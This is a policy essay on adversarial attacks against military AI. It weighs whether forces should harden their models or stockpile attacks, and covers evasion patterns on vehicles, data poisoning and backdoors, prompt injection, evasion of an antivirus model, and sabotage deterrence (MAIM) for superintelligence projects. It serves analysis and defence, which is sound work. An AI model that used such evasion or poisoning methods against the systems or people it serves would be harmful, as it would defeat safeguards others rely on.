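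These thresholds reflect only Blue's military gains and losses. A patch for an operating system also protects hospitals, companies and people in other countries, which is a reason to disclose a software flaw even when *r* is below 44 percent. That reason is weaker for a flaw in a model that finds tanks, because few civilians would benefit from a better model.

If Red were as likely to get an attack on a model as someone is to rediscover a software flaw, Blue would often have no reason to harden against the attack in the first year. Android's rate, 21.9 percent, is the only annual rate in the two studies above 17 percent, and none is close to 42 percent.

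The danger grows the longer Blue keeps the model in service. At RAND's rate of 5.76 percent a year, the chance that someone else has found a flaw after *t* years is

1 − 0.9424^*t*

if the rate stays constant. It passes 17 percent after about three years and 42 percent after about nine. Blue might therefore ignore the flaw in a model that it will replace next year and harden one that has to last a decade.

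However, someone who finds a flaw may not use it against Blue. They may report it, have no interest in Blue, or save it for a war that never comes. If only half of those who found the flaw would use it against Blue, *r* would take nearly seven years to reach 17 percent at RAND's rate. Technical difficulty causes little delay once someone has found a software flaw. Busby's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn one into a working exploit, according to Ablon and Bogart.

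Red can also get an attack by theft or observation, which rediscovery rates don't count. EternalBlue was stolen, and Blue shows the turret pattern to every Red drone the first time it drives the tank into battle. From that day, Blue can learn very little about *r* from rediscovery rates, because *r* depends on whether Red notices the pattern and how fast it can paint its own tanks. If the attack can wait, Blue would do best to finish hardening before using it.

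### Two models of stockpiling and timing

The calculation treats Red's behaviour as a fixed probability. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010) used game theory in *Would a "Cyber Warrior" Protect Us?* to study two states that respond to each other. Both states rely on the same kinds of software and look for flaws in it. A state that finds one can keep it for an attack or have it repaired, which protects both societies. The model also includes the harm that unrepaired flaws do to society. Mutual defence isn't stable in the game, because at least one state does better by choosing attack.

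Mutual defence is fragile because each state's restraint makes stockpiling safer for the other. Suppose Red reports every flaw it finds. Blue can then keep its own discoveries secret with little risk from Red. If Red finds the same flaw, it will have the flaw repaired, so Blue loses a weapon but isn't attacked. Only the harm from criminals and other third parties, or an agreement that both sides can check, gives either state a strong reason not to stockpile.

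The result depends on the assumption that a repair helps both sides. If Blue can harden its own model privately, it can defend itself and keep its attack, so the trade-off in the game largely disappears. The trade-off returns if the two states share a supplier or an open model.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of Cyber Conflict*, considered a different problem, which is when to use an attack that may not last. Their model has one attacker, who faces a new situation in each period and knows how much is at stake in it, but not how much will be at stake later. *Persistence*, *P*, is the probability that an unused attack will still work in the next period. *Stealth*, *S*, is the probability that it will still work after the attacker has used it. Let *V* be the value of having a working attack at the start of a period. Leaving aside any preference for early gains over later ones, the attacker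 should use it when the stakes *s* satisfy

*s + S × V > P × V*

or, put another way, when *s* is greater than *(P − S) × V*. The left side of the first formula is the gain from using the attack now plus the value of perhaps being able to use it again. The right side is the value of waiting.

In an invented example, each month's stakes are equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. With a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.2, the formula gives a threshold of about 59, so Blue should attack only in months when the stakes are higher. If stealth rises to 0.6, the threshold falls to about 45, because Blue has a better chance of using the attack again.

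Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Conditions favoured using it early. The stakes were high, the worm was well hidden, and it relied on four flaws unknown to Microsoft, any of which someone else might have found.

A painted pattern has little stealth, so the model supports the Belfer Center's prediction that armed forces will save attacks on AI for important moments. But the prediction also depends on the pattern's persistence. If Red retrains its vehicle model every month, a pattern that works today may fail before such a moment comes, so Blue has less reason to wait.

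The model leaves out retaliation and the danger that Red will copy the attack. Blue can allow for copying by subtracting the expected damage to its own side from the stakes. In the hardening example, an attack that Red is certain to copy and use would do 270 in damage to Blue if Blue's AI is unhardened and 150 if it is hardened. Hardening therefore reduces the damage Blue can expect from using its own attack, which is a military reason to harden that doesn't depend on rediscovery.

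### When AI finds the flaws

All the rediscovery figures date from when people had much weaker tools for finding flaws. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a language model skilled at finding software flaws, from the public. It gave selected organizations access first so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The US government has reportedly used the model too.

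Models like this should make rediscovery more common, since two teams that run similar models on the same software will probably find some of the same flaws. Herr and colleagues saw the same effect with older automated tools and warned that a widely available tool is more likely to end up in malicious hands. If AI let other people do five years' worth of searching in one, RAND's yearly rediscovery rate of 5.76 percent would rise to about 26 percent, which is above the 17 percent threshold for private hardening but still below 42 percent.

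Giving defenders early access works against this rise if they use the time well. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a widely used product, the maker repairs 100 a month, and attackers get a comparable model after six months. The attackers would find 400 flaws still open everywhere, and the other 600 still open on computers whose owners hadn't installed the patches. A longer delay would help, and so would faster repairs, which the maker has more control over.

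A government with early access to a model can use it to repair its own systems and also to collect flaws for attack. Keeping secret a flaw that the model found easily would be a considerable risk, since the next company's model would probably find it too. Before deciding that nobody else could exploit a flaw, officials could run the best available models on the software to see whether any of them finds it. A flaw that they all miss might still be worth keeping secret, at least until the next generation of models.

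These models would help Red attack the software around Blue's vehicle model more than the model itself. Finding a bug in the program that delivers images to the model is very different from computing a pattern that still works in rain and at a distance. Still, Red could use the bug to break into Blue's network and steal the model's parameters. Blue may be able to patch the program in a day, but repairing the vehicle model would take longer.

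Faster discovery also makes Blue's attacks less valuable, because Red may find and repair the weaknesses they depend on. If the attack in the worked example were worth 40 instead of 100, Blue's expected loss from a 30 percent risk of revealing it would be only 12. The threshold for hardening would fall from 42 to 27 percent while *r* was rising.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, however, the same change encourages early use. If persistence drops from 0.9 to 0.6 a month and stealth stays at 0.2, the threshold in the invented example falls from 59 to about 27. As long as the attack still worked, Blue would then use it in about three months out of four, up from two out of five.

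## How armed forces divide the work of attack and protection

A government can use its own attacks to harden its models only if the people who hold the attacks work with the people who run the models. The two groups may belong to different agencies, with different secrecy rules and budgets. Four questions help show how closely an armed force has joined attack and protection: whether it acknowledges attacks on AI as a mission, who protects its own models, whether the two groups share findings, and whether any rule keeps a model out of service until it resists attack. The United States has published more about this than its rivals have, so its arrangements are the easiest to examine.

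### The US Army's three efforts

In 2024 the US Army started three efforts on testing and protecting AI. Their names sound more aggressive than the work that officials described.

| Effort | Announced | Purpose, according to officials |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend AI** | June 2024 | Reduce the risks of algorithms that come from outside companies |
| **Break AI** | August 2024 | Find ways to test AI whose behaviour is hard to predict |
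| **Counter AI** | August 2024 | Protect the Army's AI from attack and counter the AI that adversaries use |

Break AI has the most misleading name, because the testing that Army officials have described is for reliability. Young Bang, a senior official in the Army's acquisition office, told a conference that the Army couldn't test AI the way it tests programs with predictable outputs, Federal News Network reported. His colleague Jennifer Swanson wanted the Army to be "totally confident" that a model would give soldiers the right answer, according to Breaking Defense. Blue's vehicle model could pass a reliability test on thousands of ordinary photographs and still miss a tank with a computed pattern on its turret.

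Defend AI came closer to testing whether models could resist attack. The Army drew up a framework that listed about 30 kinds of risk or attack and about 60 controls against them, and sorted models by how much risk it could accept. Bang said commanders would use the framework to decide whether a model could go into a weapon or needed more controls first. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes him contrasting weapons with business systems, where the Army could presumably accept more risk. Whether a model was fielded would therefore depend partly on how well it was protected, but a commander who badly needed it could accept the risk and use it anyway.

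Counter AI is the only one of the three that might include attacks on enemy models. Swanson spoke of "how we counter what the adversary has", which could mean fooling an enemy's AI or just shooting down the drone that carries it. She also said the Army wouldn't tell its adversaries how it planned to counter them, so in this case secrecy does prevent us from knowing which she meant. In October 2024 Bang mentioned "counter-counter AI" and asked how the Army could give soldiers "five seconds, a minute, 10 minutes", so he seems to have had a brief advantage in mind. An attack that works for ten minutes could be useful even against an opponent that retrains its models every month.

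Swanson expected "some linkage" between the efforts, with lessons from Defend AI helping Counter AI. She was describing a hope, however, and neither she nor Bang mentioned a procedure for passing findings on. The Belfer Center, by contrast, argues that lessons from attack help defence.

The Army intended all three efforts to feed into Project Linchpin, its programme for buying and building AI, which it expected to fund fully in 2026. An office that buys AI can require protection in its contracts. But the officials were describing plans, and the 60 listed controls will have no effect until someone is required to apply them.

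### The National Security Agency and Cyber Command

The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect the AI in national security systems and at defence companies. The centre's staff therefore work in the same agency as people who break into foreign systems. An engineer who has fooled a foreign model could warn a colleague who protects a similar American one, and lessons from attacking AI would then improve its defence in practice as well as in the laboratory.

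The agency also has reasons to keep such an attack to itself, as it did with EternalBlue, especially if the American model belongs to a company that would also send the fix to customers abroad. Any warning based on a secret operation would be secret too, so outsiders can't tell how often the two sides of the agency exchange findings about AI.

Cyber Command, which has long shared its chief with the NSA, attacks foreign networks and defends American military ones. In 2024 it set up a task force to bring AI into its operations. According to The Forge's essay on Australian counter-AI, the command and China's Information Support Force have AI tools that automate hacking and "counter adversarial AI", but the essay doesn't explain the last phrase. Automated hacking uses AI as the weapon, so it wouldn't show that either force attacks other states' models. The best public evidence that findings from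 defensive work are passed to forces that attack is still DARPA's plan to share the results of SABER's red team with Cyber Command.

### Speed in the January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy ordering the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

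A critic in Inkstick, a magazine on security and foreign policy, concluded that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also ordered metrics for "mission impact", and a tool that kept failing would presumably score badly on them. "Alignment" is also an awkward term here, because it usually refers to whether a model does what its developers and users intend, not whether an enemy can fool it.

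In a passage that bears more directly on hardening, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must remove obstacles to rapid fielding. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. If the Pentagon itself required models to survive a red team before soldiers used them, the board could waive that requirement. Hegseth also wanted officials to approach "equities" as if the country were at war. In the Pentagon, the word often means the interests of the offices involved in a decision, so he may not have been thinking of secret flaws.

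The strategy comes close to acknowledging attack on AI as a mission. One of its seven leading projects, Swarm Forge, brings elite combat units together with technology companies to discover ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". Fighting against them could include fooling a drone's model with painted patterns, but also catching the drone in a net. If the same units try out their own AI and fight against AI, they are well placed to notice a flaw that both sides share. The unclassified memo doesn't mention poisoning, prompt injection or red teams, and outsiders can't know whether its classified annexes do.

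Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. If a company releases a model on 1 March and the Pentagon deploys it on 31 March, Red's engineers can start sending it inputs a month before soldiers use it. A Pentagon red team that also starts on 1 March and needs eight weeks will finish on 26 April, after soldiers have used the model for 26 days. If the next version replaces it at the end of June, soldiers will have used the model for more than a quarter of its service life without the red team's results.

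Frequent updates can also stop Red's attacks from working. But if an attack still works on the new version, Red can keep using it while the Pentagon's test results go out of date.

Public figures suggest that the budget also favours adoption. The administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 3,650 times the maximum value of the three known SABER contracts. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since data centres are expensive and the Pentagon also funds AI security in other ways. The administration may not get the $46 billion, which was in a package that needed reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget measures through the Senate by simple majority. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion* reports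 that the White House budget director has acknowledged that this route is probably closed.

### What Congress requires

Congress sets much of American defence policy through a yearly law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains several provisions on protecting military AI:

| Section | Requirement | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
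| **1512** | A department-wide policy on AI security and a review of current practice | Policy by 16 June 2026, report on the review by 31 August 2026 |
| **1513** | Security standards for companies that develop, run or store the department's AI | Progress report by 16 June 2026 |
| **1533** | A standard method for assessing AI models | Method by 1 June 2027, assessment of major systems by 1 January 2028 |
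| **1535** | A committee on advanced AI, including that of adversaries | Report by 31 January 2027 |

Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that most of the act's AI provisions are in its title on cyberspace, next to those on cyber operations and cybersecurity. That placement seems to have shaped their content. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists threats including prompt injection, jailbreaks, model theft, tampering and "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in a saved model file. The list omits evasion, though it isn't meant to be complete, and another part of the section calls for testing to ensure resilience against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Still, an official who worked through the list could secure the files, servers and suppliers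 behind Blue's vehicle model without ever testing whether it recognizes a painted tank.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) does cover poisoning, along with insider threats and tampering by adversaries. Its strictest requirements for contractors should match the protection of national security systems. But Congress also ordered the defence secretary to weigh the benefits of security against "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI. This is the earlier comparison between *p × r × D* and *C*, with lost time included in the cost of hardening. Three weeks later, Hegseth in effect gave his answer in his memo. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold compare the memo with the provision and expect the department to favour speed.

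Section 1533 is the most likely source of a rule that makes fielding depend on resistance to attack, because it calls for testing procedures and a process to approve each use of a model. But Congress set no minimum performance. The mandatory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and exclude undeployed research systems. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. Blue's vehicle model might serve 40 analysts and choose targets for an artillery brigade, and the law wouldn't require anyone to assess it. By January 2028, when the first assessments are due, the department could also have gone through many new models under the 30-day rule.

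The committee under section 1535 must study both the department's own use of advanced AI and the threat from adversaries' AI. It could therefore combine findings from work on attack and protection, but Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. By the end of June, three months after the deadline for setting it up, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed.

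Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is an older rule that comes closest to the precondition claim, though it concerns the force's own weapons and does not limit attacks. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former intelligence official quotes its requirement for "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" testing. The 2023 edition also requires autonomous weapons to work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. A drone that picks its own targets should therefore have to cope with tanks painted to fool it before it enters service. The directive probably doesn't cover a model that only marks vehicles for an analyst.

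Officials can also skip the directive's senior review for an "urgent military need", although the 2026 act requires them to tell Congress within 30 days and explain why. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, due within 90 days, so the wording on countermeasures may have changed. The directive's demand for realistic testing isn't much use without enough testers, and the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its central efforts to test and evaluate major weapons.

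### The unfinished act for fiscal 2027

Both chambers have worked on stronger provisions for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version of the act by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). When the bill was before the House armed services committee, it included a programme to record, analyse and repair flaws and incidents in the department's AI, MeriTalk reported. The programme would address a weak point in the red-team cycle, the step from a finding to a repair. The bill would also speed up the approval and deployment of new models, which could conflict with the programme if a reported flaw ought to delay a release.

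The Senate version would have the department name a senior official for "adversarial AI" by March 2027 and set up a governance structure for it by January 2028, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation. A single official could ensure that attackers' findings reach the people who protect models. But "adversarial AI", like "counter-AI", is ambiguous. If it means the AI of America's adversaries, the official may have nothing to do with hardening American models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee also proposed detailed rules on human judgement in autonomous weapons while urging the department to "maximize uses" of them.

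Congress had not passed the act by mid-November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain after the midterm elections, with the parties divided over total spending and military action against Iran. Negotiators may still drop any of these provisions.

### Models bought from companies

The Pentagon can't harden a commercial model alone, because the company that sells it controls the training. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a conference in April 2026 that "we have to write better contracts". According to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*, he wanted the government and its suppliers to share risk under those contracts. Traditional contracts suit equipment that stays the same for years. When a model keeps changing, they can leave unclear who must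 respond if someone finds a flaw.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put more of the burden on the companies, saying they had "a responsibility" to be careful with models that could serve as cyber weapons, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). He was mainly worried about what such models could do to others. An executive order from the same week lets companies voluntarily submit models to the Defense Department for examination before release. Michael suggested that the government could spend 30 days on the examination, and he hoped to find weaknesses in power grids and hospitals that a new model could exploit.

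The same 30 days could help with hardening. In the earlier example, a red team that gets the model on 30 January, a month before release, finishes its eight weeks of work on 27 March, four days before soldiers receive the model. But the team would have to test whether an enemy can mislead the model, and the examination Michael described mostly tests how well the model can attack. That examination would also show the government new flaws in other people's software, so the government would have to make more equities decisions.

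Michael said the number of government employees using AI each month had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months. Many of them may use it without depending on it, for example to draft emails they could write themselves. But the increase suggests that *D*, the damage from a successful attack, is growing faster than Congress assumed when it set its deadlines.

Opponents can study many of the same models that armed forces use. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that they don't need to breach the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy the behaviour of the public models underneath. Such a copy is also a good surrogate for designing attacks. The Cipher Brief reports that, under current contracts, soldiers can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud. This limits the exposure because an enemy can't capture the parameters along with a drone,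 but soldiers lose the model if an enemy cuts the connection.

Company secrecy can also hinder oversight. The Brennan Center doubts that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to check proprietary systems. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 8 October 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Pentagon could learn from the reports about flaws it would otherwise miss, but voluntary guidance wouldn't oblige a company to fix them.

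The government has a way to exclude a supplier. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it normally applies to foreign vendors whose products might introduce vulnerabilities, in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to lift limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The episode shows that the department will try to remove a model over the conditions on its use, but it doesn't show that the department would remove one for being vulnerable to attack.

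### China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) discusses the idea of attacking AI more openly than the Pentagon does. Defense One reported that the PLA's newspaper has recommended striking an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power together. This recommendation doesn't establish that the PLA has units trained for such attacks, or a pattern that fools an American drone. Officers writing in a military newspaper may be describing what they hope to build, or trying to win support for it.

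The evidence of what China has fielded concerns uses of AI other than counter-AI weapons. According to The Cipher Brief, China is deploying autonomous drones quickly, and the PLA has used DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, in modernizing its military healthcare. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told the outlet that China also runs models it doesn't publish, so outsiders have limited knowledge of what they can do. That secrecy would also make it harder for American engineers to build a good surrogate.

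In a 2024 study for CSET, Sam Bresnick reviewed articles in Chinese-language journals and found that Chinese defence researchers are also concerned about the security and reliability of the PLA's own AI. Such articles show that Chinese experts know about the problem, but not that anyone who controls funding has acted on it.

To protect Chinese models, companies such as RealAI sell testing tools that would also help an attacker, and China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it easy for the PLA to draw on civilian firms. This could make it very easy to move between attack and protection, but the sale of a tool doesn't prove that the PLA uses it for both. Chinese theory about attack also doesn't show whether a Chinese weapon must resist such attacks before it enters service.

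The 2026 NDAA bans DeepSeek's products from the Pentagon, which makes it less likely that American and Chinese forces both use models built on DeepSeek's. If American cyber units found a hidden instruction that misled DeepSeek's models, they would have less reason to fear that it would also mislead their own military's models, although prompt injection may carry over between models with no common origin.

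Outsiders know little about how much China spends on military AI. The Forge's essay reproduces estimates of annual spending on military AI research from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British research organization. They put China's spending between $0.3 billion and $1.6 billion, based on a CSET study of 2020 data, and American spending between $0.8 billion and $2.5 billion. Neither estimate separates attack from protection. The essay also claims that the United States spent about $875 billion on AI in 2022, which can't be right because the table beside it puts the country's entire defence budget at $767 billion. This error is a reason to treat the essay's claims about secret capabilities with caution too.

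### NATO, Britain, Australia and Russia

NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist worked with the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, on Kunertova's study. The study isn't NATO policy, but it suggests how an alliance might divide the work. Cyber operators, electronic-warfare units, special forces and missile crews could all help disable an opponent's AI. If so, each would attack AI only occasionally, alongside its main job. Special forces who cut a cable to a data centre learn nothing about fooling a vehicle-recognition model, so most of these attackers would have little to pass on to the people who protect one.

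Kunertova is sceptical of expensive protection because armed forces want cheaper equipment and she expects cost, weight and endurance to limit shielding and other hardening. She means mainly physical protection, but a drone too cheap to carry shielding may also be too cheap to carry a larger, hardened AI model. She recommends that NATO rehearse secondary ways of passing information instead of just digitising its current procedures. A force that has practised without its AI loses less when an attack succeeds, whichever enemy unit carried it out.

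The Forge describes Britain's approach as "defensive resilience", but this is a commentator's label and doesn't show what British cyber units do in secret. Some of the country's best-known work on attacks against AI takes place outside the armed forces. The AI Security Institute, which helped to show that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, is part of the government's science and technology department. Both the British and Russian defence ministries can use its published findings.

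The Forge essay calls for Australia to specialize in counter-AI, which implies that it has not yet done so. The essay mentions that the Australian Signals Directorate, which like the NSA both spies and protects networks, has begun using machine learning to detect threats, but this does not protect the AI itself. Australia also relies on American and British suppliers for advanced components, so it may depend on them to repair flaws in purchased equipment. The essay criticizes ethical frameworks as bottlenecks, much as Hegseth criticizes testing. Requiring systems to pass a red team before fielding would probably draw the same complaint.

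Russia's practice is easier to see than its policy. The striped trucks and the tyres on aircraft wings suggest that Russian forces try to deceive machine vision, which they can do without a special counter-AI organization. The trucks could also help Russia protect its own models cheaply. Ukraine can copy the stripes, so Russian engineers could fly drones over their own striped trucks and add the pictures to the training data, though it isn't possible to tell from photographs of the trucks whether they have done so.

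## Whether hardening steadies or unsettles relations between rivals

If Russian engineers train their models on pictures of striped trucks, Ukraine can no longer use those stripes to hide its own trucks from Russian drones. Russia would have protected itself by taking a defence away from Ukraine. When two rivals both attack each other's AI and harden their own, each side's repairs can leave the other less safe.

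### The security dilemma

Political scientists speak of a *security dilemma* when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel threatened. The second state responds, the first takes the response as proof of hostility, and both may end up worse off although neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the danger depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. The other is whether states can tell each other's defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Together these give four situations:

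| | **States can tell defence from attack** | **States can't tell them apart** |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | Very stable | A security dilemma, but both sides can still make themselves safe |
| **Attack has the advantage** | No security dilemma, though a state may still choose aggression, and its weapons give warning | The most dangerous case |

A rival would struggle to tell whether a red team is meant for defense or attack. Suppose Red's spies learn that Blue has hired 30 engineers to fool vehicle-recognition models. They would see the same computers, printed patterns and test ranges whether the engineers meant to fool Blue's models or Red's. DARPA has said that its SABER program covers ways to attack an adversary's drones, so an opponent would be right to suspect a double purpose. Blue could show that its team is defensive by sending every finding to the people who repair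 its models, but Red could rarely see this happen.

The repaired model protects Blue, but it also makes Blue's guns more dangerous, because Blue's artillery fires at what the model marks and the model is now harder to deceive. It seems easier to classify because it is protective and doesn't fool anybody's drones, but hardening it is like putting thicker armour on a tank, which also helps the tank attack.

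It is less clear which row applies. Attackers have a large advantage in laboratory tests, but their advantage outdoors is much more doubtful. A government that has read only the laboratory results may still think it is in the most dangerous of the four situations and act on that belief.

### Why both sides might break in early

In his 2021 study of cyber competition for CSET, Wyatt Hoffman describes how such a rivalry could get worse. He focuses on machine learning models that guard computer networks by spotting intruders or malicious files. He assumes leading states will come to rely on these models and that the models' known weaknesses will persist. He calls the outcome he describes a possible worst case and doesn't estimate its likelihood.

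In Hoffman's account, attackers need early access. The Skylight Cyber researchers who got past Cylance's antivirus model could study it because it was a commercial product. When they added text to 384 malicious files, the model accepted 84 percent of them. A state's most sensitive networks aren't on sale, and repeated probing would alert the defender. The attacker's best chance may be to break in while the model is still in training, long before any attack, and steal it or plant a backdoor. In one experiment Hoffman cites, tampering with 1 percent of the training data was enough to make a model accept marked malicious files 97 percent of the time.

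Defenders have a different reason to break into networks. They can't harden a model against every attack, so they want to know which attacks their rival has built. They can find that out in the rival's own network or in a third country's network where the rival is operating.

The victim can't tell these two motives apart. An intruder who copies a model to learn from it could also use the copy to design an attack, and the victim may have no quick way to check whether the model is still safe. Each intrusion gives the other side a reason for one of its own. The pressure grows in a crisis, because a state with an attack tailored to one version of a model may want to use it before an update makes the attack ineffective.

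Some invented numbers show how much of this depends on leaders misreading each other. Suppose Red believes there is a 5 percent chance that Blue is about to attack, and that a Blue about to attack would break into Red's network with probability 0.95. If a purely defensive Blue would break in with probability 0.1, the chance that an intruder means an attack is coming is

0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.33

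Suppose learned models make defensive intrusions more useful, and their probability rises to 0.6. The same calculation then gives about 0.08. Each intruder should alarm Red less, because defensive intrusions are now more common. But a Red that treats every intruder as the start of an attack will make that mistake six times as often. Hoffman's argument is stronger when it is based on what the intruder takes, because Blue can use a stolen model next year, whatever its intentions at the time of the theft.

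Hoffman considers two developments that might weaken his argument. If the security of learned models matures as cryptography did, defenders will no longer need to know their rivals' attacks in advance, but attackers will have even more reason to sabotage a model before its owner finishes it. If research instead reaches a dead end and models stay easy to fool, attackers won't need to break in early, but defenders will be even more eager to learn which attacks their rivals are preparing.

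He also mentions reasons to be less worried. States have rarely answered cyber operations with force, and some scholars think such operations can ease a crisis by giving leaders a milder way to respond. If an attack on an unfamiliar model takes months to prepare, a state can't retaliate that way immediately.

The argument applies only loosely to Blue's vehicle model, because Red can capture a drone instead of breaking into a laboratory, and Blue can learn about Red's patterns by photographing Red's tanks. It applies better to models that never leave a guarded building, such as those that analyse intelligence or detect missiles.

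### The case for leaving some weaknesses in place

Nuclear strategists have long worried that a state can be too well protected. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) explains why. Nuclear powers have a strong motive to avoid war with each other as long as each has a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate even after a devastating attack. If Blue could destroy most of Red's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest, it might be tempted to strike first. Red might fear this whatever Blue intended, and respond by building more missiles or firing them early in a crisis.

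The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty put this reasoning into law. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Each could keep up to 100 interceptors at each of two sites, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. Both governments left most of their people exposed so that neither had to fear that the other could strike without suffering retaliation. The treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, but such an agreement may not last. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences.

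This precedent fits most military AI poorly. If Blue's model learns to recognize painted tanks, Red can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The precedent fits much better when the model searches for Red's nuclear missiles. Ellison and colleagues list concealment and mobility among the ways to keep a second strike secure. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) gives disguising a mobile missile launcher in drone imagery as an example of an evasion attack.

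Suppose Red has 50 such launchers, Blue's model finds 90 percent of them, and Blue can destroy whatever it finds. Five launchers would survive a first strike. If Red discovers a pattern that cuts the model's detection rate to 60 percent, 20 would survive. If Blue then hardens its model and restores the old rate, only five would survive again, and Red has a new reason to fear a surprise attack. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that autonomy in a system able to threaten nuclear forces may undermine stability, even if the system has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

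The advice is the reverse for a model that warns of incoming missiles. If somebody fools Red's warning model into reporting an attack that isn't happening, Blue may suffer, so Blue is safer when Red hardens that model. A general rule for or against hardening would therefore be wrong in one of these two cases, and a single model that analyses satellite pictures might do both jobs.

### Deterrence by sabotage of AI projects

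Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a kind of mutual vulnerability for the development of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to build it might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, by anything from hacking that degrades a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), and claim that the leading AI powers are already in it. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

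When states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI development, hardening can be a provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, advise states not to protect AI development from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also urges states to keep the parameters of advanced models away from terrorists, and the same security measures would hinder a rival's spies. The two aims are compatible only if a company's security can stop terrorists but not a rival's intelligence service.

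The proposal has drawn a good deal of criticism. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival sabotages, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Let *V* be the value of success to Red, *m* the chance that Blue sabotages the project, and *K* whatever sabotage costs Red beyond the loss of the project. Red does better to continue if

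(1 − *m*) × *V* > *m* × *K*

If *K* is zero, Red should continue unless sabotage is certain. With *V* at 100 and *m* at 0.8, the threat deters Red only if *K* is more than 25. Destroying a data centre would impose a large extra loss, since the hardware is worth billions of dollars, while quietly spoiling a training run would impose very little. Threatening to destroy data centres is therefore the stronger deterrent, but carrying out the threat is also more likely to start a war.

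Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Slowing a rival down is less than deterring it, so this is a partial concession, but they also doubt that any state would press on in the face of such a response.

Another difficulty is that rivals can't easily see how far a project has got, which is the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage make the race safer. A government with poor information might also bomb a harmless project. Rivals may also have little time to act. David Abecassis,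 another critic, fears that once AI systems design their own successors, they could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney both doubt that states could identify a saboteur or retaliate as reliably as they could after a nuclear attack. The reply to this objection is more convincing. MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, as with attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, so the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage. An unidentified saboteur could still cause a war if the victim blamed the wrong country.

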